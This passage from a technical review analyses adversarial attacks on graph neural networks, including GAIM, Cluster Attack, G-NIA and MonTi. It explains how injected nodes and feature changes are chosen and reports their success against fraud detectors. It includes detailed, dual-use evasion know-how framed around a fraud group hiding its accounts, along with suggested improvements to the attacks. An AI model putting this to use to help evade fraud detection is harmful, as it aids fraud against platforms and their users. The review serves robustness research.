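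The attacks described so far add the same vector to every chosen node. *GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a linear surrogate model to tailor the changes to each node. For each candidate $i$ and each node $j$ that $i$ can influence, it looks for the change to $i$ that does most to move $j$ from its predicted class to another. Each feature contributes separately in a linear network, so the best change is easy to find. The attacker moves each feature to whichever end of its range helps, then keeps only the changes that contribute most, up to the feature budget.

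A candidate's score is the largest number of nodes it can flip into any one class. Counting only one class avoids combining conflicting changes. Since $i$ can have only one set of features, Yang and colleagues build its final change from the most common changes in the separate solutions. They count each flipped node for only one candidate, so this is another form of greedy coverage, but it computes flips on a surrogate instead of assuming them. GAIM still misses targets that flip only when several nodes are altered together, such as the one with a threshold of 0.2.

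GAIM altered 2% of the features of each of 1% of nodes, with the best-connected 10% off limits. This lowered a GCN's accuracy from 86.3% to 67.6% on Cora and from 85.0% to 61.1% on PubMed. Tailoring the changes to each node accounted for much of the drop on Cora, where accuracy fell only to 77.7% when Yang and colleagues made the same change to all the altered nodes.

The GAIM paper's comparison with earlier attacks is less convincing. In its rerun of InfMax-Unif, the GCN's accuracy on Cora was 83.5%, higher than after random selection (82.6%), whereas Ma and colleagues had reported 68.8%. GAIM's advantage over their best InfMax results is about one percentage point on Cora and six on PubMed, and the two set-ups differ. Against a graph attention network on Cora, even the rerun of InfMax-Unif did better than GAIM, lowering accuracy to 52.7% compared with GAIM's 61.2%.

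GAIM also lowered a GCN's accuracy on Reddit from 94.1% to 73.1% by altering 0.1% of the nodes. However, the attacker could set a feature to the highest or lowest value found across all features in the dataset, so some altered values may have been far outside that feature's normal range.

A variant of GAIM counts only nodes that the network currently assigns to a chosen class. This is closer to what a fraud group needs, and restricting the count further to the group's own accounts would be simple.

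### Dividing a budget among nodes

Instead of limiting the number of altered nodes, an attack can limit the total size of the feature changes. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* derives the best way to divide this budget in a linear GCN when the attacker can alter every node. The size of each node's change should be proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d}$, where $\tilde d$ is its degree plus one. Multiplying by $\hat A$ leaves this allocation unchanged:

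$$\sum_{w}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\tilde d_w}}\sqrt{\tilde d_w}=\frac{\tilde d_v}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v}}=\sqrt{\tilde d_v}$$

The sum runs over $v$ and its neighbours. No allocation grows under this multiplication, so none can have a larger total effect.

The resulting attack, SepAttack, uses the same proportions when the attacker can alter only some nodes, but the paper presents this as a heuristic. The linear problem has an exact solution in this case too. The attacker can divide the budget according to the leading right singular vector of the block of $\hat A^2$ whose rows are the targets and whose columns are the nodes they can alter. Both methods maximize the total shift in the network's outputs rather than the number of flips, so they have the same weakness as RWCS.

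The paper also tests a single-target version of SepAttack. With five feature changes on Cora, it succeeded on 23.0% of targets when it altered the target itself, and on 19.0% when it altered only the target's neighbours. Indirect changes can therefore be almost as effective as direct ones, at least on a sparse graph. The attack in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) also selects a limited number of nodes to attack through, but again for one target at a time.

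### Reusable attacks and joint success

Universal attacks also choose a few nodes that affect many targets. Zang and colleagues find these anchor nodes by going through the training nodes one by one. Whenever the current anchors fail to change a node's predicted class, they make approximately the smallest adjustment to the anchors' weights that would change it. After each pass, they keep the anchors with weights above 0.5.

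*A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (Dai, Zhu and Luo, 2020) describes an attack that aims to make the model assign every target to a particular class. The attacker takes three existing nodes from that class, connects two injected nodes to each, and optimises the injected nodes' features. The attacker can then link any target to the three existing nodes. The average success rate was 83% across three citation networks, but on Cora it ranged from 54.6% to 95.1% depending on the class.

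Other papers use "universal" differently. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), for example, it describes attacks that work on different model architectures.

Zang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both tested each target in a separate graph, so their success rates don't measure how often an attack succeeds on all the targets at once. Linking all the targets in the same graph weakens the attack. Suppose an anchor has three neighbours of its own. In a GCN, its message to each target is 44% weaker if the attacker links it to twelve targets instead of one, because its degree is higher. The injected nodes in Dai and colleagues' attack lose even more influence, because their messages pass through the linked node, and its degree reduces the weight on both edges. If the linked node has three neighbours of its own and two injected nodes, the injected nodes' influence on each target falls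 by 61%.

Linking several targets to the same anchor can also make them interfere with one another. Twelve fraudulent accounts linked to one anchor are all within two hops of each other, so in a two-layer graph neural network each account's features can make the others look more fraudulent.

The number of changes alone makes the joint version unrealistic for large target sets. Zang and colleagues used an average of about eight anchors on Cora. Flipping the links between that many anchors and all 1,000 test nodes would take about 8,000 changes in a graph with 5,278 edges. They also tested a global attack, which altered 53 edges once for all the nodes. It succeeded 16.21% of the time, compared with 84.21% for their universal attack, although the global attack had a far smaller budget.

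A universal attack might still work on a small group whose members all belong to one class. To find out, a tester should link every member to the anchors in the same graph and then count how many predictions flip.

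## Dividing the targets among injected nodes by clustering

An attacker who injects several nodes has to decide which targets to link to each one. An injected node's best features depend on its targets, but the best grouping of targets depends on which features would mislead the network about them. Cluster Attack (Wang et al., 2022) therefore considers each target alone first, finding the injected-node features that would best mislead the network about it. It then groups targets for which these features are similar and gives each group one injected node.

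### How the attack works

The attacker can query the network for class scores but can't see its parameters. They first link one injected node to a single target and leave the other injected nodes unconnected. The linked node starts with random features. If the features are binary, the attacker switches them one at a time in random order, keeping each switch that lowers the loss (the clipped distance from the desired wrong label). This gives an estimate of the ideal features for a lone injected neighbour of that target, meaning those that mislead the network most. Wang and colleagues call these ideal features the target's "adversarial vulnerability".

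Continuous features have too many possible values for this search, so the attacker estimates a gradient. They measure the loss with a small random vector added to the current features, and again with the same vector subtracted from them. Averaging many such vectors, each weighted by the difference between its two losses, gives an approximate gradient, and the attacker moves the features in the opposite direction.

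Once every target $t$ has an ideal feature vector $a_t$, the attacker divides the target set into groups $T_1,\dots,T_N$, one for each injected node, so that the vectors within a group are as close together as possible:

$$\min_{T_1,\dots,T_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T_i}\|a_t-c_i\|^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the average of the ideal vectors in group $i$. Wang and colleagues use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with $N$ provisional centres, assigns each target to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its targets, and repeats these two steps until no target changes group. The objective never increases, but the algorithm can stop at a division that isn't the best.

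The attacker then links each injected node to all the targets in its group and gives it the features $c_i$. If the features are binary, the attacker rounds the average, so each feature takes the value that most of the group's ideal vectors have. Once all the edges are in place, the attacker uses more queries to refine the injected nodes' features, minimising the loss over the whole target set, with the optional term that protects bystanders.

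### An example with one feature

Suppose each node has a single feature, four targets have ideal values of 0, 1, 9 and 10, and the attacker has two injected nodes. Suppose also that a target flips if its injected neighbour's value is within 1.5 of the ideal. The table shows some possible groupings before refinement.

| Grouping | Values of the injected nodes | Cost | Targets flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
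| {0, 1} and {9, 10} | 0.5 and 9.5 | 1 | 4 |
| {0} and {1, 9, 10} | 0 and 6.67 | 48.7 | 1 |
| {0, 9} and {1, 10} | 4.5 and 5.5 | 81 | 0 |
| {0, 10} and {1, 9} | 5 and 5 | 82 | 0 |

In the best grouping, {0, 1} and {9, 10}, every target is 0.5 from its injected node, so the sum of squared distances is 4 × 0.5² = 1. In the grouping {0, 9} and {1, 10}, every target is 4.5 away, and the sum is 4 × 4.5² = 81.

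K-means finds the best grouping here even from a poor start. If the centres begin at 0 and 1, the targets at 1, 9 and 10 all join the second centre, which moves to 6.67. The target at 1 is now closer to the centre at 0 and switches groups. The centres move to 0.5 and 9.5, and nothing changes after that.

### Why placing edges amounts to clustering

Wang and colleagues prove that choosing the injected edges is equivalent to dividing the targets into groups. The proof requires that each target gets exactly one injected edge and that no edges join injected nodes to one another.

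Let $B_{ij}=1$ if injected node $i$ has an edge to target $j$, and 0 otherwise. Because there are no edges between injected nodes, $B$ describes all the new edges. A division of the targets into groups gives a matrix with $B_{ij}=1$ whenever target $j$ is in group $i$. Each target belongs to one group, so its column contains a single 1, as the first condition requires. Conversely, a matrix with a single 1 in each column gives a division, with target $j$ in the group whose row contains the 1 in column $j$. Each of these steps reverses the other, so the divisions correspond one-to-one with the edge placements that meet the first condition.

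With four injected nodes and ten targets, there are about 848 million ways to place ten edges between them, but only $4^{10}$, or about a million, meet the condition that each target gets exactly one edge. Some of the excluded placements may be better. For example, an attacker might give up on a target with a hundred neighbours and use that target's edge on another that needs two. If injected nodes could also link to one another, each division would correspond to $2^6=64$ different graphs.

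The equivalence shows that every division of the targets is a possible attack, but not that k-means finds the best one. The attacker still needs a way to rank the divisions, and k-means ranks them by the distances between ideal features, without considering how far a target's injected neighbour can be from the ideal and still cause the target to be misclassified.

This can lead to the wrong grouping. Suppose three targets have ideal values of 0, 4 and 6, and they flip if the injected value is within 3, 1.4 and 0.5 of the ideal, respectively. With two injected nodes, k-means pairs 4 with 6, because that gives the smallest sum of squared distances to the cluster means, which is 2. But no single value flips both, since one needs a value of at most 5.4 and the other at least 5.5. Pairing 0 with 4 gives a sum of 8, but an injected node with value 2.8 flips both, and the other injected node can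 flip the third target. Refinement can't fix the k-means grouping because it changes only the features, not the edges.

### The error bound

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse Cluster Attack can be than the best attack under the same conditions. They assume that each target's loss depends only on the features of its own injected node, so that the total loss is $\sum_t \ell_t(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the feature vector of the node injected next to $t$. They also assume that the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the ideal:

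$$m_t\|x-a_t\|^2\ \le\ \ell_t(x)-\ell_t(a_t)\ \le\ M_t\|x-a_t\|^2$$

Let $M$ be the largest $M_t$, $m$ the smallest $m_t$, and $D$ the lowest possible clustering cost. If $L_{\text{cluster}}$ is the loss with the best clustering and $L_{\text{best}}$ the lowest loss possible, then

$$L_{\text{cluster}}-L_{\text{best}}\ \le\ (M-m)\,D$$

To prove this, compare both losses with the loss in the unattainable ideal case, where every target gets its own ideal features. The clustering's squared distances from the ideal vectors add up to $D$, so its loss exceeds the ideal loss by at most $MD$. The best attack also gives all the targets in a group the same injected features, so its squared distances add up to at least $D$, and its loss exceeds the ideal loss by at least $mD$. Subtracting gives the bound.

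In the one-feature example, $D=1$, so if $M=3$ and $m=1$, the clustering's loss is at most 2 above the lowest possible. If every target's loss grows at the same rate, $M=m$ and the clustering is optimal.

The bound is much weaker for the loss that the attack uses. Because this loss stops at zero once a target has the desired wrong label, many feature vectors usually reach the minimum. The lower inequality then holds only with $m_t=0$, and a single such target makes $m=0$. The bound becomes $MD$, which follows directly from the definition of $M$ without using any property of the best attack. It also limits the loss, not the number of targets that keep their labels. It assumes exact ideal features and the best clustering, but the attack only estimates both. With binary features, rounding the centres can double the clustering objective.

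In practice, clipping also makes similar targets harder to recognise. Once the loss reaches zero, switching another feature can't lower it, so the search leaves the remaining features at their random starting values. Suppose two targets have identical ideal features, the starting values are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each search flips its target after trying half the features. Their estimates would then differ by chance in about three eighths of the features, or 537 of Cora's 1,433. An attacker could reduce this noise without extra queries by using the unclipped loss to find the ideal features.

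### When each target feels more than its own injected node

Wang and colleagues argue that a direct neighbour usually has more influence than nodes farther away, and they assume that an injected node affects no targets other than its own. This assumption is reasonable for targets far apart but doubtful for a connected group. In a two-layer GCN, an injected node can influence any node within two hops, including its targets' neighbours, which may be targets in other groups. Targets that share an injected node also influence each other, even if they had no connection before.

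The assumption also leaves out the effect of group size. The attacker finds each target's ideal features with an injected node that has only one edge. In the attack itself that node may have several, and a GCN gives less weight to messages from nodes with more edges. In the linear two-layer network from earlier sections, the influence of injected node $u$ on target $t$ is

$$[\hat A^2]_{tu}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t\tilde d_u}}\Big(\frac1{\tilde d_t}+\frac1{\tilde d_u}\Big)$$

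if they have no neighbours in common. For a target that had four neighbours before the attack, this is 0.192 if the injected node has one edge, 0.118 if it has two, and 0.085 if it has three. Sharing an injected node among three targets therefore cuts its influence on each by 56%, even if all three have the same ideal features.

### Success rates on citation networks

In their main tests, Wang and colleagues attacked GCNs on Cora and Citeseer with at most four injected nodes. They chose the targets at random and counted only a particular wrong label as success. The table shows each attack's average success rate over 100 runs.

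| Graph and number of targets | Cluster Attack | Nettack, one node at a time | Nettack, all nodes added at once | Fake Node Attack | G-NIA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 3 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 | – | 0.07 |
| Cora, 5 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.58 | – | 0.08 |
| Cora, 7 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.54 | – | 0.04 |
| Cora, 10 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.52 | – | 0.05 |
| Citeseer, 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
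| Citeseer, 5 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Citeseer, 7 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Citeseer, 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

With three targets, Wang and colleagues injected three nodes, one per target, so the 0.99 on Cora measures how well the search for features works on isolated targets, without clustering. Sharing injected nodes among ten targets lowered the figure to 0.72.

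The results for five targets allow a rough estimate of how much the success rate drops when two targets share a group. Dividing five targets into four groups gives one pair and three single targets, unless a group is empty. If the attack succeeds on 99% of the single targets on Cora, an overall rate of 93% implies that it succeeds on about 84% of the paired targets. The same calculation for Citeseer gives about 73%. These pairs are the easiest to mislead together, at least by the attack's own measure, because k-means is meant to pair the two targets with the most similar ideal features.

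Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why sharing an injected node among several targets makes the attack less effective. The node has to compromise between the features that would be ideal for each target, and its extra edges weaken its message to each one. Their experiments don't separate these effects. A tester could do so by giving each target its own injected node and also linking that node to a few unrelated existing nodes, which would weaken the message without requiring a compromise.

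Cluster Attack's advantage almost disappears as more targets share the injected nodes. On Cora, it leads the best alternative by 31 percentage points with three targets but by only two with ten, 0.72 to 0.70. Each rate for ten targets comes from 1,000 attacked nodes, so if the outcomes were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about two points. The two attacks may therefore be equally good in this setting. Matching the baselines is still a significant result because Cluster Attack relies on a limited number of queries, while the baselines had no such limit and Fake Node Attack also had full access to the network.

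With an average of 0.72, all ten targets would flip together in only about 4% of runs if the outcomes were independent.

### How much the clustering contributes

To test the clustering, Wang and colleagues replaced the targets' ideal features with random ones, again with ten targets and four injected nodes on Cora. The success rate fell from 0.72 to 0.62, so most of the attack's success doesn't depend on grouping similar targets. Even with random groups, refining the features beat Fake Node Attack and the version of Nettack that adds all its nodes at once.

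The ten-point difference is too large to be chance, but better grouping may not explain all of it. Using random ideal features randomizes both the groups and the injected nodes' starting features. A better test would keep the true ideal features, assign the targets to groups at random, and start each injected node at its group's average. The random version also doesn't need the queries that find the ideal features, which are ten of every fourteen queries. Another useful test would keep the random groups and spend those queries on longer refinement.

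In a separate test with ten targets, the success rate rose with the number of injected nodes, as expected if sharing is the main difficulty.

### Targets with many neighbours

On both citation networks, Cluster Attack was generally less successful on targets with more neighbours. Because each target gets only one injected edge, the attacker can't compensate by giving well-connected targets more.

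This limit matters much more on dense graphs. The table shows results with four injected nodes on two larger networks, with any change of label counted as success.

| Graph | Average degree | Cluster Attack, 12 targets | 16 targets | TDGIA, 12 targets | 16 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv (a citation network) | 14 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Reddit | 100 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

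One injected edge has little effect on a node that already has 100 edges. The low success rate on Reddit is therefore weak evidence that the network would withstand an attacker who can inject more edges. G-NIA's rate of over 92% on Reddit isn't comparable, because Tao and colleagues used a much sparser extract of the graph, with fewer than four edges per node, and allowed up to 11 injected edges for three targets.

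Well-connected targets can also make the attack less effective on other targets. Suppose the one-feature example has a fifth target, with an ideal value of 4 and so many neighbours that one edge can never flip it. K-means adds it to the group {0, 1}, whose centre moves from 0.5 to 1.67. The target at 0 is now more than 1.5 from the centre and no longer flips. Refinement may move the injected node back, but the attacker could avoid the problem by leaving targets that one edge cannot flip out of the calculation of the centres.

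### Groups with a single goal

Clustering should help most when the target set mixes classes. In a linear network, the same injected features are ideal for all targets that share both a correct class and a desired wrong class, provided the correct class remains the strongest rival to the wrong one. Cora's seven classes give 42 such pairs, so ten random targets can easily need more than four kinds of injected node. A fraud group has only one pair, from fraudulent to benign. In this simplified case, every injected node can have the same features, and the grouping only determines how many targets share each node.

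This suggests grouping the targets by their labels, which requires no queries. *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* (2024) describes a similar approach. It starts each group with the node that has the highest score from label propagation, a method that spreads label information along edges, and considers adding only nodes that the attacker wants misclassified under the same label. It shortlists the candidates that would leave that label with the largest lead over the others in the group's combined label distribution, then adds the one with the highest propagation score. As in Cluster Attack, it connects each selected node to only one injected node.

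Choi and colleagues later tested Cluster Attack on fraud groups. Their attacker couldn't query the victim model, so they used a version from the official code that follows the gradients of a surrogate model. The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified when the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture. GraphSAGE and GAT (a graph attention network) are general-purpose models, and the last three are fraud detectors.

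| Network | GossipCop-S, before | After | YelpChi, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 46.70 | 43.67 | 87.14 | 86.97 |
| GraphSAGE | 26.04 | 39.89 | 43.81 | 43.72 |
| GAT | 11.29 | 24.88 | 35.12 | 45.16 |
| CARE-GNN | 48.02 | 57.12 | 29.79 | 30.13 |
| PC-GNN | 55.62 | 61.83 | 59.13 | 58.34 |
| GAGA | 21.68 | 22.09 | 28.00 | 28.02 |

On GossipCop-S, the attack clearly hid more fake articles from four of the six networks, but against the GCN it exposed more than it hid. On YelpChi, it had a clear effect only on GAT. Choi and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of choosing the number of clusters for groups of different sizes.

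The budget may be another reason. On GossipCop-S, it averaged 52 injected nodes and 2,356 edges for fewer than 12 targets. Cluster Attack uses one edge per target, so it can use at most 12 nodes and 12 edges. Every target can have its own injected node, which leaves nothing to cluster. These results are therefore a poor test of how well Cluster Attack divides targets when injected nodes are scarce.

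The optimised features may also have contributed little in these tests. When Choi and colleagues replaced the matching surrogates with a GCN, the misclassification rates of the three fraud detectors on GossipCop-S changed by at most 0.04 percentage points. If the features had been tailored to the victim, changing the surrogate would probably have changed these rates more. Running the same attack with features copied from random existing nodes would show whether the optimisation had any effect.

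## Training a model to generate injected nodes for a whole target set

Cluster Attack runs a new search for every target set. An attacker with many target sets can instead train a generator, a neural network that takes the graph and the targets as input and outputs injected nodes. The attacker can then apply the generator to targets not used in training. G-NIA, from 2021, generates one node from an average of the targets. MonTi, from 2025, generates many nodes at once and represents each target separately.

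### How G-NIA builds a node

Tao and colleagues began with an attack that optimises the injected node separately for each target. It worked on nearly every target but was too slow to repeat thousands of times, so they trained G-NIA to produce a similar node in one pass.

G-NIA first uses a trained graph neural network to compute a vector representing the target from its features and neighbourhood. A feature network takes this vector and vectors that represent the classes, and outputs the injected node's features. An edge network then scores the nodes that the injected node could connect to, and G-NIA connects it to the highest-scoring ones. During training, the attacker adds the new node to the graph, computes the loss from the resulting prediction, and uses the gradient to adjust the feature and edge networks. The network under attack (or its surrogate) stays fixed.

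The order matters because the edge network can use the new features, but the feature network has to finish before any edge exists. Training the two networks together on the same loss eases this restriction, because the feature network can learn what kinds of edges usually follow.

Against a GCN, G-NIA succeeded on 99.90% of single targets on Reddit and 98.76% on ogbn-products. It did about as well as optimising each node separately, which achieved 100% and 98.60%. Choi and colleagues got 94.9% when they reran G-NIA on the same extract of ogbn-products, but only 68.0% on PubMed.

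### Making discrete choices trainable

An edge either exists or doesn't, and many datasets have binary features. If a generator keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges, a small change in a score usually doesn't change which edges are kept, so the gradient is zero. Training also gives no information about whether an edge with a slightly lower score would have worked better.

Both generators use a technique called Gumbel-Top-k. For each option $j$ with score $s_j$, the attacker draws a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1 and keeps the $k$ options with the highest values of

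$$s_j+\epsilon N_j,\qquad N_j=-\log(-\log U_j)$$

Because the noise $N_j$ follows the Gumbel distribution, option $j$ comes first with probability $e^{s_j/\epsilon}/\sum_i e^{s_i/\epsilon}$. A large $\epsilon$ makes the choice almost uniformly random, and a small one makes the option with the highest score almost certain to come first. The table gives the probability that each of three possible edges comes first.

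| $\epsilon$ | Score 0.9 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

MonTi starts with $\epsilon=10$ and multiplies it by 0.63 after each pass through the training data until it reaches 0.01, which takes about 15 passes. This decay makes the generator explore widely at first and then settle on its choices.

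Noise alone doesn't supply a gradient. For that, training uses a soft version of the choice,

$$\frac{\exp\big((s_j+\epsilon N_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big((s_i+\epsilon N_i)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how evenly the values are spread. The altered graph contains only whole edges, but the attacker computes the gradient as if each edge were present to the degree that the soft version gives. This substitution, called the straight-through estimator, is only an approximation. It can push a score in the wrong direction when a whole edge has a very different effect from a fraction of one.

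### What an average leaves out

To attack a group, G-NIA replaces the single target's representation with the average of all the targets' representations. This extension is easy because the rest of the method stays the same, but different groups can have the same average.

Suppose each target's representation is a single number $r$, and the best injected neighbour for it has the value $-r$. One group has two targets at 0, and another has one target at +1 and one at −1, so both groups average 0. An injected node with value 0 is ideal for both targets in the first group. The second group needs two injected nodes, one with value −1 linked to the target at +1 and one with value +1 linked to the target at −1. A feature network that receives only the average gets the same input for both groups, so it can't produce different nodes for them.

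The edge network can partly compensate for this because it scores each possible connection separately, so it could avoid linking an injected node to a target that the node's features don't suit. But it can't change those features, so one of the two targets would lack a suitable neighbour.

The average also leaves out the number of targets. Three identical targets have the same average as one, but in a GCN, an injected node connected to all three sends each a weaker message and may need more extreme features to compensate.

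An average probably loses little information for a fraud group, whose members all need to be reclassified from fraudulent to benign. It loses more for groups with several classes, or with members in very different neighbourhoods.

In tests on groups of three nearby targets, G-NIA misled the GCN on 92.62% of targets on Reddit and 63.51% on Citeseer, compared with 99.90% and about 86% for single targets. The attack was less successful on groups even though those tests allowed the injected node several edges, while the single-target tests allowed only one.

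The main reason may be the use of a single injected node rather than averaging, because the node's features have to work for all three targets, however well the attack represents them. To separate the two effects, a tester could optimise the injected node directly for each group. If that also succeeds on about 63% of targets on Citeseer, the single node is what limits the attack, whereas a much higher success rate would mean the generator is.

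Tao and colleagues found that G-NIA outperformed earlier attacks, including AFGSM, which uses a fast gradient approximation to choose the injected node's edges and features. For single targets, Choi and colleagues list AFGSM at 74.9% and G-NIA at 94.9% on ogbn-products, and AFGSM at 65.8% and G-NIA at 68.0% on PubMed. They took the AFGSM figures from an earlier paper, where the GCN's error rates before the attack were slightly different, so the two-point difference on PubMed means little.

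### How MonTi represents a group

MonTi uses a transformer, a neural network that takes a set of vectors and repeatedly updates each one with information from the others. Each vector represents a target, an injected node, or a candidate, which is an existing node near the targets that the injected nodes may also connect to.

MonTi first chooses candidates from all nodes within two hops of a target. If there are more than 128, a small network scores each node using its features, its degree, the number of targets it is connected to, and its representation in the surrogate model, and MonTi keeps the 128 with the highest scores. The scoring network also receives the mean representation of the targets, so MonTi still relies on an average at this stage.

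MonTi then computes a vector of 64 numbers for each target and candidate from its features, degree and representation in the surrogate. It includes degree because a node with many neighbours is harder to influence. The injected nodes have no features yet, so they start from random vectors, or from a zero vector if there is only one injected node. MonTi also adds to each node a learned vector marking it as a target, a candidate or an injected node.

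The transformer updates these vectors through attention. In simplified form, node $i$'s new vector is

$$z_i'=\sum_j a_{ij}\,Vz_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l)}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors computed from $z_i$ and $z_j$, and $V$ is a learned matrix. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when $q_i$ and $k_j$ point in similar directions, so each node can draw mostly on the nodes that matter to it.

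Attention can distinguish the two earlier groups of targets. Suppose each target's representation serves as both $k_j$ and $Vz_j$, and one injected node has $q=1$. For the targets at +1 and −1, its attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so its output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. A second injected node with $q=-1$ gets −0.76. For the two targets at 0, both nodes get 0. The injected nodes can therefore specialise when the targets are at +1 and −1, while they weight the two targets at 0 equally.

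MonTi has six such layers, each with four sets of attention weights. The injected nodes also attend to one another, so each can be adjusted to the others. In some versions, Choi and colleagues stop the targets and candidates from attending to the injected nodes, whose random starting vectors may only add noise.

### Generating features and edges together

MonTi computes the features and the edges from the same final-layer vectors. For continuous features, it keeps each value between the lowest and highest found in the original graph. Each value is therefore possible on its own, although the combination may not resemble any real node's. For binary features, MonTi uses Gumbel-Top-k to set as many features to 1 as the average node has.

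To choose edges, MonTi scores every possible connection between an injected node and a target, candidate or other injected node. The score is the cosine similarity between two vectors, each computed from one node's final vector. MonTi first connects each injected node to its highest-scoring target. It then adds the remaining edges between the highest-scoring pairs, regardless of which injected nodes they include. With three injected nodes and twelve edges, for example, one node could get ten edges and the others one each.

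Choi and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage over attacks that give every injected node the same number of edges. In a GCN, though, dividing edges evenly can give the injected nodes' messages more total weight. An injected node with $k$ edges sends each neighbour a message weighted in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k+1}$, so the total weight of its messages is proportional to $k/\sqrt{k+1}$. If all targets have the same degree, three nodes with four edges each have a combined relative weight of 5.37, while three nodes with ten, one and one edges have 4.43. An uneven division is better only if some injected nodes have much more useful features or connections than others.

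MonTi also has to use its whole edge budget, but only a small part of those edges can connect to targets. On YelpChi, the graph of reviews, an average test group has about five members, and the budget averages 25 injected nodes and 2,120 edges. Connecting every injected node to every target takes only about 124 edges. The other 94% must connect injected nodes to candidates or to one another. On GossipCop-S, the graph of news articles, at least 74% of the edges in an average group's budget can't connect to a target.

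The budget is large even compared with the number of possible edges. With 128 candidates, it covers about 58% of the connections MonTi could make for an average group on YelpChi and 27% on GossipCop-S, but only 5% on LifeIns, the graph of insurance claims. Choosing the right edges should therefore matter most on LifeIns.

The attacker trains MonTi on groups of known fraud nodes, computing the clipped-margin loss on a surrogate model, and then applies it to new groups. This requires labels for many fraud nodes besides the attacker's own. In these tests, the attacker and the victim model also had the whole graph during training, including the nodes later used as targets. Choi and colleagues leave testing MonTi on nodes that appear only after training to future work.

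### Results on ordinary networks and fraud detectors

Choi and colleagues tested MonTi on the same six networks as Cluster Attack. Three of the six are fraud detectors designed to catch fraudsters who hide among benign neighbours. CARE-GNN uses reinforcement learning to decide how many of a node's most similar neighbours to keep. PC-GNN selects neighbours with a learned distance measure and balances the classes during training. GAGA groups a node's neighbours by known label and distance, then combines the groups.

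The table gives the percentage of targets that each network misclassified when the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim.

| Network | News: before | G-NIA | MonTi | Reviews: before | G-NIA | MonTi | Insurance: before | G-NIA | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 46.70 | 75.12 | 92.60 | 87.14 | 90.93 | 92.23 | 27.72 | 33.50 | 99.47 |
| GraphSAGE | 26.04 | 67.70 | 97.05 | 43.81 | 64.56 | 65.31 | 13.70 | 13.20 | 60.97 |
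| GAT | 11.29 | 63.21 | 94.30 | 35.12 | 55.51 | 93.27 | 16.75 | 16.50 | 100.00 |
| CARE-GNN | 48.02 | 59.96 | 90.15 | 29.79 | 32.45 | 31.92 | 16.42 | 16.09 | 26.80 |
| PC-GNN | 55.62 | 62.60 | 90.12 | 59.13 | 63.18 | 69.93 | 16.17 | 16.09 | 20.64 |
| GAGA | 21.68 | 25.69 | 46.94 | 28.00 | 31.08 | 37.66 | 15.68 | 17.44 | 35.03 |

MonTi worked best against general-purpose networks. It raised GAT's misclassification rate from 11.29% to 94.30% on news articles and from 16.75% to 100% on insurance claims. Its effect on the detectors varied much more. It raised CARE-GNN's misclassification rate by 42 percentage points on fake articles, but by only two points on fake reviews.

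Choi and colleagues conclude that fraud detectors are generally more robust than ordinary networks. This holds on the insurance graph, where the largest increase for a detector was 19 points and the smallest for an ordinary network was 47. On news articles, the difference is large only for GAGA. As a share of the targets each model had classified correctly, MonTi's net gain was 86% for the GCN, 81% for CARE-GNN, 78% for PC-GNN and 32% for GAGA.

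Besides being robust, GAGA had the highest AUC of all six networks on both the news and the review graphs before the attack. Choi and colleagues suggest that it resists injection because injected nodes have no known label, so they all fall into the group of unlabelled neighbours and have limited influence on the other groups.

The weaker results on insurance claims are harder to explain. Choi and colleagues point to the graph's discrete features, which give the attacker fewer options. But the GCN and GAT failed almost completely on the same graph, so the way the detectors select and combine neighbours must also matter. The smaller edge budget may also contribute, as it averaged 24 edges per target on insurance claims, compared with 204 on news articles.

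On the insurance graph, G-NIA had almost no effect on five of the six networks, while TDGIA, which selects edges with a fixed rule and then optimises the features, raised the misclassification rate to 83.28% for the GCN and 96.60% for GAT. On the news-article graph, G-NIA was more effective than TDGIA, which left the GCN with a lower misclassification rate than before the attack. A tester who tried only one of these attacks would have reached the wrong conclusion about the GCN on one of the graphs.

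The original G-NIA injects only one node. To inject several in these tests, Choi and colleagues gave its feature network the same average of the targets each time, with a different random vector attached. The resulting nodes can differ, but each is generated without taking the others into account. Part of MonTi's lead may therefore come from using G-NIA for a task it wasn't designed for.

MonTi also outperforms G-NIA in the setting G-NIA was designed for, with one target, one injected node and one edge. It succeeded on 96.4% of targets on ogbn-products and 85.3% on PubMed, compared with 94.9% and 68.0% for G-NIA. Averaging over targets loses no information when there is only one, so at least some of MonTi's advantage does not come from how it handles groups.

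### Attacking detectors through a GCN

A real attacker may not know which detector a platform uses, so Choi and colleagues repeated the attacks on the three detectors with a GCN as the surrogate. The table compares MonTi's results using the GCN surrogate with its results using a surrogate that has the same architecture as the detector.

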